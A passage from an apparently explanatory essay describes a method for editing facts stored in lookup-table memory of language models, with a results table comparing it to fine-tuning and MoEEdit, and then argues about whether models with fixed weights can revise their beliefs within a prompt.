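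DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use similar designs, according to Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, who tested whether developers can edit facts in such a table. The difficulty is that each entry belongs to a phrase, which may occur in sentences about many facts. Their method collects several wordings of a fact and calculates how the table's output should change to produce the new answer. It then finds the changes $u_j$ to individual entries, which form the rows of $U$, by minimising

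$$\lVert AU - B \rVert^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \lVert u_j \rVert^2.$$

$A$ records which wordings use which entries, and $B$ contains the desired changes in output. The penalty $\lambda_j$ is larger for short or common phrases, because changing those would affect more text. The table below shows the results after 2,000 CounterFact edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite, another model with this kind of memory.

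| | Success | Rewording | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 94.9% | 63.6% | 43.8% |
| MoEEdit, which edits feed-forward weights | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

When the model reasoned in writing, its accuracy on questions that combined several facts was nearly three times as high as with the best competing method. After 5,000 edits, it kept over 96% of its average score on six general tests.

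Editing these entries has far fewer side effects than editing ordinary weights, but editing one fact can still affect others that share phrases with it. Over 92% of the new errors on unrelated questions involved an edited entry. About 2% of the rewordings used none of the entries edited for the fact, and these accounted for half of the failures on rewordings.

### Does a model with fixed weights revise its beliefs?

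One of the claims that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot" is that models can't revise their beliefs:

1. Understanding a subject requires an ability to revise one's beliefs about it.
2. A model's beliefs are in its weights.
3. The weights stay fixed in use.
4. So a model in use can't revise its beliefs, and doesn't understand.

The second premise doesn't account for the prompt. A model that reads in its prompt that Spain won the World Cup can use that fact for the rest of the conversation. The model doesn't keep the fact afterward, but a person with severe amnesia can understand a conversation that they will forget within minutes.

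A defender could say that the model merely goes along with the prompt, and the 99% acceptance of isolated false sentences does look more like compliance than judgement. But models also resist more when they have already given an answer and the fact is well known, as a sensible person might. Although Hernandez and colleagues trained their method only on prompts without a biography, it also worked on prompts that contained one. They take this as evidence that the model represents facts from its weights and from its prompt in a unified way. If so, it would be odd to count only the facts in the weights as possible beliefs. I think models can revise beliefs within a prompt, in whatever sense they have them, but the effect of "of course" shows that they sometimes do so for bad reasons.

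The third premise describes how developers usually run models, but they could run them differently. Suppose a company used sparse memory fine-tuning to update a model every night. If the model understood nothing about football before the first update, changing 500 of its million memory slots would hardly make it understand the game.

Limited-memory models show that a system's information can change while its weights stay fixed. They are weaker evidence that the system revises its own beliefs, because someone else may have edited the stored information.

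Whether understanding belongs to the model alone or to the model with its store depends on what is being understood. The model needs the store to give Napoleon's birthday reliably, but not to use a date correctly in a sentence. Similarly, a doctor can understand medicine while looking up doses in a reference book that has no understanding of it.

This comparison works only if the model has learned enough to identify what to look up. Feldman and colleagues' model scored up to 9.3 points higher when it was made to consult its store before answering, so it had sometimes failed to look up information that would have helped. Similarly, a doctor who doesn't realise that two drugs might interact has no reason to check a reference book, however good it is.
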